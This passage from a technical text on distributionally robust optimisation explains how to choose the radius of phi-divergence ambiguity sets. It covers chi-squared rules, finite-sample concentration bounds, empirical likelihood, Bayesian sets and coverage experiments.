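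A parametric model can shrink the radius instead. Suppose theory or experience indicates that the distribution belongs to a family with d parameters, where d is less than m − 1. Ben-Tal and colleagues estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood, centre the ball on the fitted distribution and use d degrees of freedom in the rule. The divergence between the fitted and true models has a chi-squared limit with d degrees of freedom, and grouping the outcomes into m scenarios cannot increase a phi-divergence. The ball therefore contains the true scenario probabilities at least as often as the confidence set for the full model contains the true distribution.

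For 20 demand levels and 100 observations, the ordinary KL radius at 95 per cent confidence is 30.14/200 = 0.151. If demand follows a Poisson distribution with unknown mean, only one parameter has to be estimated and the radius falls to 3.84/200 = 0.019. But if demand is not Poisson, the centre of the set converges to the wrong distribution as the sample grows, while the radius shrinks to zero, so the set eventually excludes the true distribution permanently.

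### The newsvendor experiment

Ben-Tal and colleagues test the rule on a seller who must order 12 items before knowing demand. Demand for each item is 4, 8 or 10 units, with probabilities estimated separately for each item. Unit costs range from 4 to 6, selling prices from 5 to 9, salvage values from 1 to 2.5 and penalties for unmet demand from 3 to 5. The budget is 1,000. One version of the problem maximises the total expected profit, and the other maximises the expected profit of the least profitable item.

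They compute robust orders at the 95 per cent level for N = 10, 20 and so on up to 1,000, using the Burg divergence and the Cressie–Read divergence with θ = 1/2, both with and without the small-sample correction. They keep the estimated probabilities fixed, so N affects only the radius. To compare robust and non-robust orders, they draw 10,000 probability vectors around the estimates so that about 95 per cent lie in the modified chi-squared ball.

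The robust orders have a lower mean total profit than the non-robust ones when N is small, and practically the same mean when N is large. For the least profitable item, the robust orders have a higher mean profit and a much narrower range, and they avoid substantial losses. The correction makes a noticeable difference only when N is small. The two divergences lead to different order quantities but similar profits.

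Part of the robust solution's advantage for the least profitable item may come from an arbitrary choice of the non-robust orders. Ordering 10 units of every item costs only 600, so the budget never binds and each item's order can be chosen separately. Under the estimated probabilities, the best order for the ninth item earns 3.16, while the best order for every other item earns at least 5.5. The other eleven items need only earn 3.16 each, so the non-robust problem has many optimal solutions, and Ben-Tal and colleagues do not say how they chose among them. A solver may return orders that leave several of these items close to 3.16, and a small change in the probabilities then pushes one of them below it. A fairer comparison would give each item its own best order.

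The coverage in the experiment also applies to each item separately. If the 12 samples are independent, all 12 sets contain their true distributions in only 54 per cent of cases (0.95¹²). Raising this joint coverage to 95 per cent requires 99.6 per cent coverage for each item, which increases the KL or Burg radius from 3.00/N to 5.46/N.

### Limits on the probability of a violation

Coverage also protects constraints, because a constraint that holds for every distribution in the set holds for the true one if the set contains it. A chance constraint requires the probability of some bad event, such as failing to meet demand, to be at most ε. *Data-driven chance constrained stochastic program* (Jiang and Guan, 2016) requires this for every distribution in a phi-divergence set, and proves that the requirement is equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint under the nominal distribution with a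 smaller limit ε′.

This is because a fixed decision divides the scenarios into those that violate the constraint and those that do not. Since φ is convex, the divergence needed to raise a group's total probability is smallest when the probabilities of all its scenarios are scaled by the same factor. The divergence then depends only on the two groups' totals, as if there were just two scenarios. At the limit ε′, the highest violation probability of any distribution in the ball is ε.

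| Ball | Condition for ε′ | ε′ when ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | ε′ = ε − ρ/2 | 0.040 at ρ = 0.12 |
| Modified chi-squared | (ε − ε′)²/(ε′(1 − ε′)) = ρ | 0.048 at ρ = 0.0599 |
| KL | ε log(ε/ε′) + (1 − ε) log((1 − ε)/(1 − ε′)) = ρ | 0.042 at ρ = 0.02996 |

The same reasoning gives ε′ = 0.036 for the Burg ball at ρ = 0.02996. A planner who wants at most a 10 per cent chance of failure therefore needs a plan that would have failed in at most three or four of the 100 observations. For other divergences, Jiang and Guan find ε′ by bisection. They also show that the extra caution vanishes as the data accumulate.

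The KL and Burg balls differ sharply when a plan has no violations in the sample. The plan passes under a KL ball around the sample, however few the observations, because no distribution in that ball gives weight to unobserved scenarios. Under the Burg ball with ρ = log(20)/N and ε = 0.10, it passes only with 29 or more observations.

### Guarantees at a finite sample size

The chi-squared rule gives no guarantee at any particular N. A finite-sample guarantee has to hold for every possible p⁰, and no radius achieves this for the KL ball. For example, a scenario with probability 0.1 is missing from 12 per cent of samples of 20 observations. In those samples D(p⁰‖q) is infinite, so the KL ball excludes p⁰ at every radius. The Burg ball does not have this problem, and the known bounds are on its divergence, D(q‖p⁰).

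The oldest bound comes from the method of types, in which a "type" is a possible vector of frequencies. Its proof has two steps:

- The distribution p⁰ makes the observed counts e^(−N·D(q‖p⁰)) times as likely as q does, and their probability under q is at most 1. Any type that lies further than ρ from p⁰ therefore has probability below e^(−Nρ).
- Each of the m counts is a whole number from 0 to N, so there are at most (N + 1)^m types.

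Adding up the probabilities of the types that lie too far away gives

Pr(D(q‖p⁰) > ρ) ≤ (N + 1)^m e^(−Nρ).

Setting the right-hand side to α gives ρ = (m log(N + 1) + log(1/α))/N. In the running example this is (13.85 + 3.00)/100 = 0.168, more than five times the chi-squared radius. Part of the excess comes from taking the number of types to be 101³, or about a million. Because the counts must sum to N, there are only 5,151 types, and using that number lowers the radius to 0.115.

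Agrawal (2019), in *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy*, avoids counting types. The proof splits the divergence into a comparison of one scenario with all the rest, plus a weighted divergence among the rest, and repeats this until only comparisons between two outcomes remain. For two outcomes, Agrawal shows that the average of exp(s·N·D(q‖p⁰)) is at most 1/(1 − s) for every s between 0 and 1, whatever the true probabilities. Each of the m − 1 comparisons contributes one such factor, so the average for m scenarios is at most (1 − s)^(−(m−1)). Markov's inequality, with the best choice of s, then gives

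Pr(D(q‖p⁰) ≥ ρ) ≤ e^(−Nρ) (eNρ/(m − 1))^(m−1) for ρ > (m − 1)/N.

In the large-sample limit the exponent would be (m − 1)/2 instead of m − 1, so the proof in effect doubles the divergence's degrees of freedom.

*Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar recursion but keeps the bound as a constant times e^(−Nρ). For three scenarios the constant is (12/π)(1 + e√N/2), which is 55.7 at N = 100. The table compares the 95 per cent radii for this problem and for a larger one with 100 scenarios and 1,000 observations.

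| Rule for the Burg ball | ρ for N = 100, m = 3 | Worst-case cost of A | ρ for N = 1,000, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared (large-sample limit) | 0.030 | 12.25 | 0.062 |
| Mardia and colleagues | 0.070 | 14.99 | 0.18 |
| Agrawal | 0.077 | 15.38 | 0.13 |
| Method of types, exact count | 0.115 | 17.42 | 0.33 |
| Method of types, (N + 1)^m | 0.168 | 19.83 | 0.69 |

Both newer bounds give a radius less than half that of the standard method-of-types bound. For three scenarios, the bound of Mardia and colleagues is tighter than Agrawal's up to about 410 observations and looser beyond that.

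All these radii lead to B in the example. If the frequencies stayed at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) as more data arrived, the decision maker would switch to A after about 185 observations with the chi-squared rule, 475 with Agrawal's bound and 1,550 with the standard method-of-types bound.

Some of the gap is unavoidable for a bound of this form. With two scenarios the bound is 2e^(−Nρ), and Mardia and colleagues point out that it is exact for a fair coin at ρ = log 2, where only samples of all heads or all tails are that far from p⁰. So no constant smaller than 2 can work for every p⁰ and every ρ.

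A similar bound gives the variation ball the radius that the chi-squared rule could not. Mardia and colleagues quote a result of Weissman and coauthors that implies

Pr(Σ |qᵢ − p⁰ᵢ| ≥ ρ) ≤ (2^m − 2) e^(−Nρ²/2).

In the example, 95 per cent coverage requires ρ = 0.309. The worst-case distribution then puts 0.155 more probability on the expensive scenario, and A costs 15.74 under it.

Balsubramani (2026), in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, computes the coverage exactly by adding up the probabilities of all types. The cases are uniform distributions on three to five scenarios and the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), at N = 10, 20, 40 and 80. With the chi-squared radius, coverage is slightly below the target in the smallest samples (92 per cent for four and five scenarios at N = 10) and within one percentage point of it by N = 80. The standard method-of-types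 radius is 2.5 to 5.5 times the smallest radius that achieves the target coverage, and the resulting set contains the true distribution at least 99.99 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence for the chi-squared rule when every scenario is reasonably common. But the rarest scenario in the study has probability 0.1, so the study does not test cases like the earlier one, in which a scenario with probability 0.02 reduced coverage to 85 per cent.

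Balsubramani also gives an exact formula for the probability that the sample frequencies land in any set:

−log Pr = N·D(ω‖p⁰) + C.

Here ω is the distribution of a single observation given the event, and C measures how strongly the event makes the N observations depend on one another. If the event is a failure of coverage and p⁰ is uniform, failures in different directions balance out, so ω equals p⁰, the first term is zero and C is the whole total. When p⁰ is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and so not uniform, C is still 88 per cent of the total at N = 10 and 99.9 per cent at N = 80. The formula describes what a failure looks like, but it does not make the radius easier to compute, because finding ω and C still requires a sum over types and a known p⁰.

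### The radius grows with the number of scenarios

For large m, the chi-squared quantile is close to m, so the KL or Burg radius is roughly m/(2N). Sharper inequalities cannot remove this linear growth in m. Mardia and colleagues cite results showing that, for uniform p⁰ and N ≥ 15m, the average of D(q‖p⁰) is at least about (m − 1)/(2N). They also prove that its standard deviation is at most of order √m/N, which is much smaller than the average when m is large.

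With many scenarios, the true distribution therefore lies at nearly the same distance from q in almost every sample. Increasing the radius from slightly below that distance to slightly above it raises the probability that the ball contains the true distribution from nearly 0 to nearly 1. This is why the radius in the Tucson water study hardly changed with the nominal coverage.

The worst-case cost is roughly √χ² standard errors above the sample mean, which is 2.45 standard errors for three scenarios but 11.1 for 100. The number of scenarios can also depend on how much detail is recorded. Suppose someone splits the three scenarios of the running example into 30 by recording details that don't affect the cost of any decision. The quantile rises from 5.99 to 42.56, the KL radius becomes 0.213, and A's worst-case cost rises from 11.90 to 19.49.

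The radius grows with the number of scenarios because the bound holds for every cost function, including many that the decision maker will never face. Merging scenarios that have the same cost under every decision would reduce the radius. In most problems few scenarios qualify, because two outcomes that cost the same under one decision cost different amounts under another.

### Continuous outcomes

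If the uncertain quantity is continuous, a KL ball around the sample never contains the true distribution, at any radius or sample size. The N observations are distinct points, and the true distribution gives them a total probability of zero, so the KL divergence D(p⁰‖q) is infinite. A Burg ball never contains the true distribution either, because D(q‖p⁰) is also infinite.

Other phi-divergences do not avoid this problem. When two distributions share no outcomes, the ratio is zero on one set and infinite on the other, and the divergence equals φ(0) + φ∞. This sum is finite only for divergences that can both suppress and pop scenarios, such as Hellinger and variation. For both of these it equals 2, which is the largest value either can take, so a ball large enough to contain the true distribution contains every distribution.

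The same failure can occur when the number of outcomes is finite but large. In Love and Bayraksan's electricity-planning test, neither the KL ball nor the modified chi-squared ball around the six sampled outcomes could have contained the true distribution, which has 1,280 outcomes. The chi-squared rule for setting the radius counted only the sampled outcomes.

One repair is to divide the range of outcomes into m cells and apply the rule to the cell probabilities. The decision maker must then allow for differences in cost within each cell. On a bounded interval, if the cost changes at a limited rate, this allowance shrinks like 1/m while the margin for sampling error grows like √(m/N). Their sum is smallest when m is proportional to N^(1/3), and it then shrinks only like N^(−1/3), compared with N^(−1/2) for a fixed list of scenarios. Smoothing the sample into a density also removes the infinite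 divergence.

Many users nevertheless centre a ball on the empirical distribution of a continuous quantity. They cannot use coverage to justify its radius, but Balsubramani notes that a ball can still provide the guarantee on costs that coverage was meant to secure, even if it has zero probability of containing the true distribution.

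## Setting the radius so that the worst case bounds the true cost

To bound the true expected cost of a decision, the ambiguity set only has to contain some distribution under which the decision's expected cost is at least as high as under the true distribution p⁰. The set does not have to contain p⁰ itself.

Suppose that p⁰ = (0.50, 0.42, 0.08) in the running example. Its divergence from q is 0.032 in the KL order and 0.031 in the Burg order, so both balls exclude it at the radius of 0.02996. The bound still holds comfortably, because decision A costs 8.2 under p⁰ and its worst-case costs over the two balls are 11.90 and 12.25. The sample's estimates of the first two scenarios' probabilities are badly wrong, but these errors hardly affect A's cost. The divergence measures errors in every direction, while the bound on A fails only if the errors make A's cost look much lower than it is.

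The same reasoning applies to balls around a sample of a continuous quantity, even though they never contain p⁰. Such a ball contains many reweightings of the observed costs, and the bound holds if one of them has an average at least as high as the true expected cost. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) bases its method for choosing the radius on this observation.

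### The worst case as a mean plus a margin

The leading margin in the small-radius expansion, √(2ρ) · σ for the Cressie–Read family, follows from one inequality. Write pᵢ = qᵢ(1 + dᵢ), where the q-weighted average of the dᵢ is zero. If φ is smooth at 1, the divergence is approximately (φ''(1)/2) Σ qᵢdᵢ², so the radius limits Σ qᵢdᵢ² to about 2ρ/φ''(1). The increase in expected cost is Σ qᵢdᵢ(cᵢ − c̄). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most σ times the square root of Σ qᵢdᵢ², with equality when dᵢ is proportional to cᵢ − c̄. Therefore

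worst case = c̄ + √(2ρ/φ''(1)) · σ + smaller terms.

The usual normal upper bound on an expected cost is c̄ + zσ/√N, where z is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. The two margins agree if

ρ = φ''(1)z²/(2N).

With N = 100 this gives 0.0135 for the KL and Burg balls and 0.0271 for the modified chi-squared ball.

*Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) proves that the smaller terms vanish faster than 1/√N whenever the cost has finite variance. The paper scales φ so that φ''(1) = 2 and writes the radius as ρ/n, so its ρ corresponds to z² here. *Higher-Order Expansion and Bartlett Correctability of Distributionally Robust Optimization* (He and Lam, 2021) derives the next terms. For an expected cost, the first is the skewness term of the Cressie–Read expansion. For A at these radii, it adds nothing for the modified chi-squared ball, 0.15 for the KL ball and 0.30 for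 the Burg ball.

The worst-case cost has the same leading terms as the normal bound, but it is easier to minimise because it keeps the convexity of the original problem. The normal bound includes the standard deviation of the cost, which is generally not convex in the decision even when the cost is, so the bound can have many local minima.

### Empirical likelihood and one degree of freedom

Statisticians had a version of this radius long before researchers in robust optimisation needed it. Art Owen's empirical likelihood method, published in 1988, assigns a weight wⱼ to each of the N observations and measures the weights by their product, which is largest when every weight is 1/N. For a candidate value μ of the expected cost, let R(μ) be the largest value of Π(Nwⱼ) over all weights that give a weighted average cost of μ. Owen's theorem states that if the cost has a finite, positive variance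 and μ⁰ is its true expected value, then −2 log R(μ⁰) converges to the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

The link with the ambiguity set is exact. Observations of the same scenario share their weight equally at the optimum, and taking logarithms gives

−2 log R(μ) = 2N × the smallest D(q‖p) among distributions p with expected cost μ.

Here p may put weight only on observed scenarios. The Burg ball is convex, so the expected costs of its members fill an interval. The true expected cost μ⁰ lies in that interval exactly when −2 log R(μ⁰) ≤ 2Nρ. Setting 2Nρ to a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom therefore gives the interval the required coverage.

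The radius does not depend on the number of scenarios because the bound concerns only one number, the mean cost. By the expansion above, shifting the mean from c̄ to μ⁰ takes a divergence of about (μ⁰ − c̄)²/(2σ²). Multiplied by 2N, this is N(c̄ − μ⁰)²/σ², the square of a single standardised error. Duchi and colleagues extend the result to every smooth phi-divergence, with the factor φ''(1) in the radius.

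Letting distributions in the Burg ball also put positive probability on unobserved scenarios can only raise the upper bound. If costs are bounded, the increase is at most of order 1/N, so the large-sample coverage is the same.

A 95 per cent interval leaves out 2.5 per cent on each side. A decision maker who needs only the upper bound can use the 90 per cent quantile of the chi-squared distribution, 2.706, which is 1.645². The table compares the rules for decision A at a nominal 95 per cent. It lists radii for the KL and Burg balls, and the modified chi-squared ball uses twice these radii.

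| Rule | ρ | Large-sample chance that the ball contains p⁰ | Modified chi-squared | KL | Burg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One degree of freedom, upper bound only | 0.0135 | 74% | 10.42 | 10.56 | 10.71 |
| One degree of freedom, both bounds | 0.0192 | 85% | 10.88 | 11.08 | 11.30 |
| m − 1 degrees of freedom | 0.0300 | 95% | 11.60 | 11.90 | 12.25 |

Under the first rule, all three worst cases are below 11, so the decision maker keeps A. Under the m − 1 rule, all three are above 11, so the decision maker switches to B. Both rules use the same data and a nominal 95 per cent, but the percentage refers to a different event in each. The m − 1 rule covers every possible cost function, which requires a margin of 2.45 standard errors, whereas the first rule covers only A's cost and requires 1.645. The decisions differ because B's cost of 11 is 2.04 standard errors above A's sample mean, which is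 between the two margins.

The wider guarantee has no benefit in this problem, because A is the only decision with an uncertain cost. Under the m − 1 rule, splitting the three scenarios into 30 raised A's worst case over the KL ball to 19.49. With one degree of freedom, the split leaves it at 10.56, because the worst-case distribution multiplies the frequencies of all scenarios with the same cost by the same factor.

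The choice of A is still not very secure. In the middle row, the KL and Burg balls lead to B and the modified chi-squared ball leads to A. There is no theoretical reason to prefer a one-sided confidence level of 95 per cent, and the decision changes from A to B as the level rises, at about 96.4 per cent for the Burg ball, 97.2 for the KL ball and 97.9 for the modified chi-squared ball.

### Bounding the best achievable cost

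The argument so far concerns a decision fixed before anyone sees the data. In practice the decision maker minimises the worst-case cost over all decisions and reports the minimum. Duchi and colleagues ask whether that minimum is a valid upper bound on the lowest expected cost achievable under p⁰. They prove that its coverage of this optimal value converges to 95 per cent with the one-sided radius above, under these conditions:

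- φ is three times differentiable near 1;
- the set of feasible decisions is closed and bounded;
- the cost changes with the decision at a limited rate, which may depend on the outcome but must have a finite second moment;
- the cost of at least one decision has a finite second moment;
- only one decision is optimal under p⁰.

The third and fourth conditions make the expansion hold for all decisions at once. The reported minimum is then approximately the smallest value of c̄(x) + zσ(x)/√N over all decisions x. In a large sample, only decisions close to the true optimum can attain this value. The minimum therefore behaves like the ordinary normal bound for the true optimum, which does not depend on the data.

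The most demanding condition is that the optimal decision be unique. If several decisions are tied under p⁰, the reported minimum is the smallest of several bounds, and it covers the optimal value only if all of them do. For two tied decisions with independent sampling errors, coverage falls to 0.95², or about 90 per cent, and for ten to about 60 per cent. Duchi and colleagues give the exact limit for the general case, but it depends on the unknown set of optimal decisions.

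An earlier result by Lam and Zhou (2016), in *The Empirical Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Uncertainty in Sample Average Approximation*, avoids this condition but needs a larger radius. They use the fact that the expected gradient of the cost is zero at an unconstrained optimum. With d decision variables, this adds d equations to the one for the optimal value, so their Burg radius uses d + 1 degrees of freedom. The coverage is then at least the nominal level in large samples, whether or not the optimum is unique. For 20 decision variables, the 95 per cent quantile is 32.7, compared with 3.84 for one degree of freedom.

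The true cost of the chosen decision is at least the optimal value, so an upper bound on the optimal value may not bound that cost. In a smooth problem with a unique optimum in the interior, the difference is usually negligible. The chosen decision differs from the optimum by order 1/√N, and because the expected cost is flat at the optimum, the extra cost is only of order 1/N. The difference can matter when the sample is small or when quite different decisions have nearly the same expected cost.

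These results also assume independent observations. If neighbouring observations in a sequence resemble each other, the variance of the sample mean exceeds σ²/N. Suppose the costs of the optimal decision at observations k steps apart have correlation 0.5ᵏ. The variance of the sample mean is then about three times σ²/N, and the limit that Duchi and colleagues derive implies that a nominal 95 per cent interval covers the optimal value only 74 per cent of the time. To correct for this, they split the sequence into blocks, compute a bound from each and set the margin by how much the bounds differ.

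### One radius for every decision

To guarantee a bound for whatever decision emerges, without relying on a unique optimum, a decision maker needs the bounds for all decisions to hold simultaneously, so the radius must cover the largest standardised error over all decisions. Lam proves that the right radius in large samples is ρ = u/(2N), where u is the 95 per cent quantile of the maximum of G(x)² over all decisions x. Each G(x) is a standard normal variable, and the correlation between G(x) and G(y) equals the sample correlation between the costs of x and y. For a finite list of decisions, u can be estimated by drawing the correlated normal variables many times, recording the largest square in each draw, and taking the 95 per cent quantile of the recorded values.

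Lam's theorem covers both upper and lower bounds. It requires the cost of every decision to vary by at least some minimum amount, and the largest deviation, over all decisions, of the cost from its mean to have a finite second moment. The costs must also form a Donsker class, meaning that the central limit theorem holds for all of them simultaneously. They do if the cost changes with the decision at a limited rate, as in the conditions above. Decision B fails the first requirement, but this does no harm because its worst-case cost always equals its true cost.

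If the decision is a single number, such as an order quantity, Lam gives an approximation that needs no simulation. The quantile u solves

Pr(χ²₁ ≥ u) + (L/π)e^(−u/2) = 0.05,

where χ²₁ is a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom and L measures how much the standardised cost changes as the decision runs through its range. If all decisions have perfectly correlated costs, L = 0 and the rule reduces to one degree of freedom. If the costs of the two extreme decisions are uncorrelated, L is at least π/2. At L = π/2 the solution is u = 5.54, so the radius for N = 100 is 0.0277.

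The m − 1 rule is the opposite extreme, because it covers every possible cost function on m scenarios. The largest squared standardised error over all these functions is N Σ (p⁰ᵢ − qᵢ)²/qᵢ, again by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and this is the goodness-of-fit statistic behind the rule. The rule is therefore too cautious unless the options could include any cost function.

Problems with linear costs fall in between. Suppose every decision's cost is a fixed amount plus a linear combination of d uncertain quantities. Any distribution with the correct means of those quantities then gives the correct expected cost for every decision, so the ball only needs to contain one such distribution. Duchi and colleagues show that setting the radius for this requires at most d degrees of freedom. For a portfolio of five assets and a smooth divergence with φ''(1) = 1, the radius is 11.07/(2N), however many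 return scenarios there are. In the running example, every mixture of A and B costs a fixed amount plus a share of A's cost, so the one-sided radius of 0.0135 protects whichever mixture the decision maker selects.

### A smaller set from a Bayesian guarantee

In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gupta (2015) reaches a similar radius from a different guarantee. Gupta treats the true distribution as random, with a prior that the data update to a posterior. The set must be chosen so that each decision that satisfies the robust constraint also satisfies the true constraint with a posterior probability of at least 95 per cent. The posterior is conditional on the data, and the data determine which decision is selected, so the guarantee also holds for the selected decision.

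Gupta illustrates the difference between the usual and Bayesian guarantees with a manager who stocks many products. The usual guarantee limits how often the bound fails among products that have the same true demand distribution but different sales samples. The Bayesian guarantee limits how often it fails among products with the same sales data, whose true demand distributions differ. This second guarantee depends on the prior describing the products fairly.

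For constraints that are concave in p, including limits on expected cost, Gupta proves that a smallest convex set with this guarantee exists in the large-sample limit. With a finite list of m scenarios, this set is the modified chi-squared ball of radius z²/N around the posterior mean, with z = 1.645 for 95 per cent. The one-sided rule with one degree of freedom gives the same radius. Any set that contains the true distribution with 95 per cent posterior probability must be larger in at least one direction, by a factor of about √χ²/z, where χ² is the 95 per cent quantile with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Phi-divergence balls with the m − 1 radius are larger by this factor in every direction. The factor is 1.49 for three scenarios and 6.7 for 100.

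The smallest set is only a limit and may fail to meet the guarantee at a finite N, so Gupta also constructs sets that meet it at every sample size. With a uniform prior, one of these is a Burg ball around the posterior mean with radius log(1/0.05)/(N + m). For 100 scenarios and 1,000 observations the radius is 0.0027, compared with 0.062 under the m − 1 rule. For the running example it is 0.0291, barely below 0.02996. The posterior mean also gives slightly more weight to the expensive scenario than q does, so A's worst case is about 12.6 and the decision maker chooses B.

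The smaller sets' advantage depends on concavity. Gupta proves that for a certain convex quadratic constraint, any set with the guarantee must be about as large as the usual confidence sets. Under mild conditions, decisions based on the smaller sets also satisfy the true constraint in large samples, with high probability over repeated samples.

Later Bayesian methods move the uncertainty to a parametric model. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) places an ambiguity set around a parametric distribution and finds that, with a small Kullback–Leibler set, the method trades off the posterior mean of the cost against its standard deviation. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2024) optimises the worst case over sets built from posterior beliefs about the model's parameters.

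### Coverage in experiments

Lam tested the radii on a seller who orders a product before knowing demand, which is roughly exponential with mean 20. In the first test, Lam fixed the order at 30 units, restricted demand to a limited number of values, and drew 1,000 samples of 30 observations each. The aim was a 95 per cent interval for the expected loss. The Burg ball with m − 1 degrees of freedom covered the true value in 99.6 per cent of samples when demand had five possible values, and in nearly all samples when it had ten or more. With one degree of freedom, coverage was 94 to 95 per cent. With continuous demand, where the ball never contains p⁰, coverage was 91.9 per cent for 20 observations and 94.4 per cent for 80.

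The second test requires the intervals for 20 different order quantities to hold at once, again at a nominal 95 per cent.

| Demand | N | One degree of freedom | Lam's radius for all decisions | m − 1 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five values | 20 | 85.6% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Five values | 80 | 86.8% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| Continuous | 20 | 82.4% | 92.8% | not defined |
| Continuous | 80 | 85.1% | 95.3% | not defined |

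The radius with one degree of freedom clearly misses the target, though it was not designed for this task, while Lam's radius comes close even with 20 observations. With five demand values and 20 observations, Lam reports coverage of 94.8 per cent for the upper bounds alone and 94.4 per cent for both bounds together. Nearly all the failures are therefore failures of the upper bound, which protects against underestimating the cost.

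Duchi and colleagues tested intervals for the optimal value in harder problems. One is a portfolio of 20 assets, and another is an order for 20 items. The others estimate a conditional value-at-risk, under a mixture of normal distributions and under mixtures with power-law tails. Each cell below gives the coverage of the worst-case interval, then the coverage of the ordinary normal interval, over 1,250 samples at a nominal level of 95 per cent.

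| N | Portfolio | 20-item order | Value-at-risk, normal | Value-at-risk, tail exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.2 / 89.2 | 30.1 / 91.4 | 91.8 / 95.0 | 29.0 / 100 |
| 100 | 91.0 / 93.8 | 77.7 / 85.6 | 94.2 / 94.4 | 46.3 / 100 |
| 1,000 | 95.3 / 95.2 | 92.8 / 94.3 | 94.6 / 94.7 | 53.1 / 98.5 |
| 10,000 | 96.4 / 95.5 | 94.7 / 94.9 | 94.4 / 94.4 | 66.9 / 94.7 |

With heavy tails, the worst-case interval needs 100,000 observations to reach 94.2 per cent coverage. Duchi and colleagues attribute the low coverage in the value-at-risk problems to remaining optimism in the upper bound. They give the divergence in these runs as φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2, which is inconsistent with the paper's scaling. That function would widen the intervals by a factor of √2 and push large-sample coverage above 99 per cent, so the runs probably used φ(t) = (t − 1)².

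These results give little support for using the worst-case interval as a statistical tool, because the normal interval covers the optimal value at least as often in almost every small-sample case. The reasons to use the robust problem are its convexity and the decisions it produces, and coverage experiments do not measure the quality of those decisions.

Lam and Zhou's larger radius does better once the sample is moderately large. In a quadratic problem with one decision variable, their interval covers the optimal value in 79 per cent of samples of size 10, 97 per cent of samples of size 50 and 99 per cent of samples of size 100, compared with 72, 84 and 84 per cent for the normal interval. Each figure comes from only 100 samples, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

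### Small samples and corrected radii

Some undercoverage remains however large the radius is. Lam and Zhou also estimate the average of the worst 10 per cent of a standard normal quantity, which is 1.755, and with 10 observations their interval covers it in only 39 per cent of samples. Reweighting the sample cannot give a value above the largest observation, and the largest of 10 normal observations exceeds 1.755 in only 33 per cent of samples. The true coverage therefore cannot exceed 33 per cent at any radius, so the reported 39 per cent was slightly too high by chance.

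A milder version of the problem affects decision A. Suppose that p⁰ is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and N = 100. The nominal 95 per cent upper bound then has an actual coverage of about 92 per cent for the modified chi-squared ball, 93 per cent for the KL ball and 94.5 per cent for the Burg ball, calculated by summing the probabilities of the samples in which it fails. The bound fails in samples with too few high-cost outcomes. These samples have both a low mean and a low standard deviation, so the margin is smallest when the sample mean most underestimates the true cost. The skewness term in the expansion partly offsets this effect, and it is twice as large for the Burg ball as for the KL ball.

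For two-sided intervals the effects of skewness on the two ends largely cancel, and He and Lam show that the remaining coverage error is of order 1/N. They remove this error too, by multiplying the radius by 1 + b/N, where b depends on φ and on the moments of the cost. For the expected cost of a fixed decision and the Burg ball,

b = K/2 − S²/3,

where K is the fourth central moment divided by σ⁴ and S, the skewness, is the third central moment divided by σ³. A decision maker can estimate both from the sample without spoiling the correction.

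For decision A, K = 6.72 and S² = 5.01. The table applies He and Lam's formulas to a nominal 95 per cent interval with N = 100.

| Ball | Predicted coverage before correction | b | Increase in radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burg | 94.8% | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| KL | 94.2% | 6.9 | 6.9% |
| Modified chi-squared | 93.4% | 13.7 | 13.7% |

The Burg ball needs the smallest correction here, and its b is the same at every confidence level. He and Lam show that a constant b requires φ'''(1) = −2φ''(1) and φ''''(1) = −3φ'''(1), which no other member of the Cressie–Read family satisfies. For the other balls, b must be recomputed for each confidence level. The correction is designed for two-sided intervals, so an upper bound used alone still has the larger error, of order 1/√N.

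## Setting the radius as the rate at which underestimation becomes rare

The rules so far start from a probability, usually 5 per cent, and the radius they give shrinks as data accumulate. Van Parys and colleagues instead fix the rate at which the chance of underestimating a cost must fall as N grows, and look for the lowest prediction that achieves it. They search nearly every way of turning a sample into a predicted cost, including methods that don't use ambiguity sets.

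A predictor is a function V(x, q) that gives a predicted cost for decision x when the sample has frequencies q. It must be continuous in both arguments, and the same function applies at every sample size. Ignoring the order of the observations loses nothing, because they are independent. If p is the true distribution, disappointment is the event

Σ pᵢcᵢ(x) > V(x, q),

in which the decision costs more on average than predicted. Statisticians often judge an estimate by its squared error, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike. A decision maker with a budget to keep has more to fear from underestimates.

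The requirement is that the probability of disappointment falls at least as fast as e^(−ρN), for every decision x and every distribution p that could be the true one. Formally,

lim sup as N → ∞ of (1/N) log Pr(disappointment) ≤ −ρ.

Only the exponent counts, so a factor such as N³ or 1/√N in front of e^(−ρN) makes no difference.

Among the predictors that meet this requirement, V₁ is at least as good as V₂ if V₁(x, q) ≤ V₂(x, q) for every x and every q. Usually no predictor is best under such a comparison, because one is lower on some samples and another is lower on others. Van Parys and colleagues prove that in this case there is a unique best predictor, the worst-case expected cost over the Burg ball of radius ρ. A one-variable search over α computes it.

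### Why the sample average fails

The sample average approximation uses V(x, q) = Σ qᵢcᵢ(x). By the central limit theorem, its error is approximately normal with mean zero, so the probability of disappointment tends to one half. More data make the underestimates smaller but not rarer. If the true distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), decision A has an expected cost of 8, and about half of all samples of 100 have a mean cost below 8.

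A predictor avoids this if V(x, p) is above the true cost for every p. Since q converges to p, the prediction then converges to a value above the true cost, and disappointment occurs only when the sample is unusual. Adding even a small constant to the sample average makes the probability of disappointment fall exponentially, but the rate depends on the true distribution and may be very slow. The remaining problem is to find the smallest margin at each q that guarantees the rate ρ for every true distribution.

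### Sanov's theorem

Sanov's theorem gives the rate at which unusual samples become rare. If the true distribution is p, the probability that the sample frequencies fall in a given set is roughly e^(−Nd), where d is the smallest value of D(q‖p) over all q in the set. Only the nearest point of the set matters for this rate, because frequencies farther from p are exponentially less likely.

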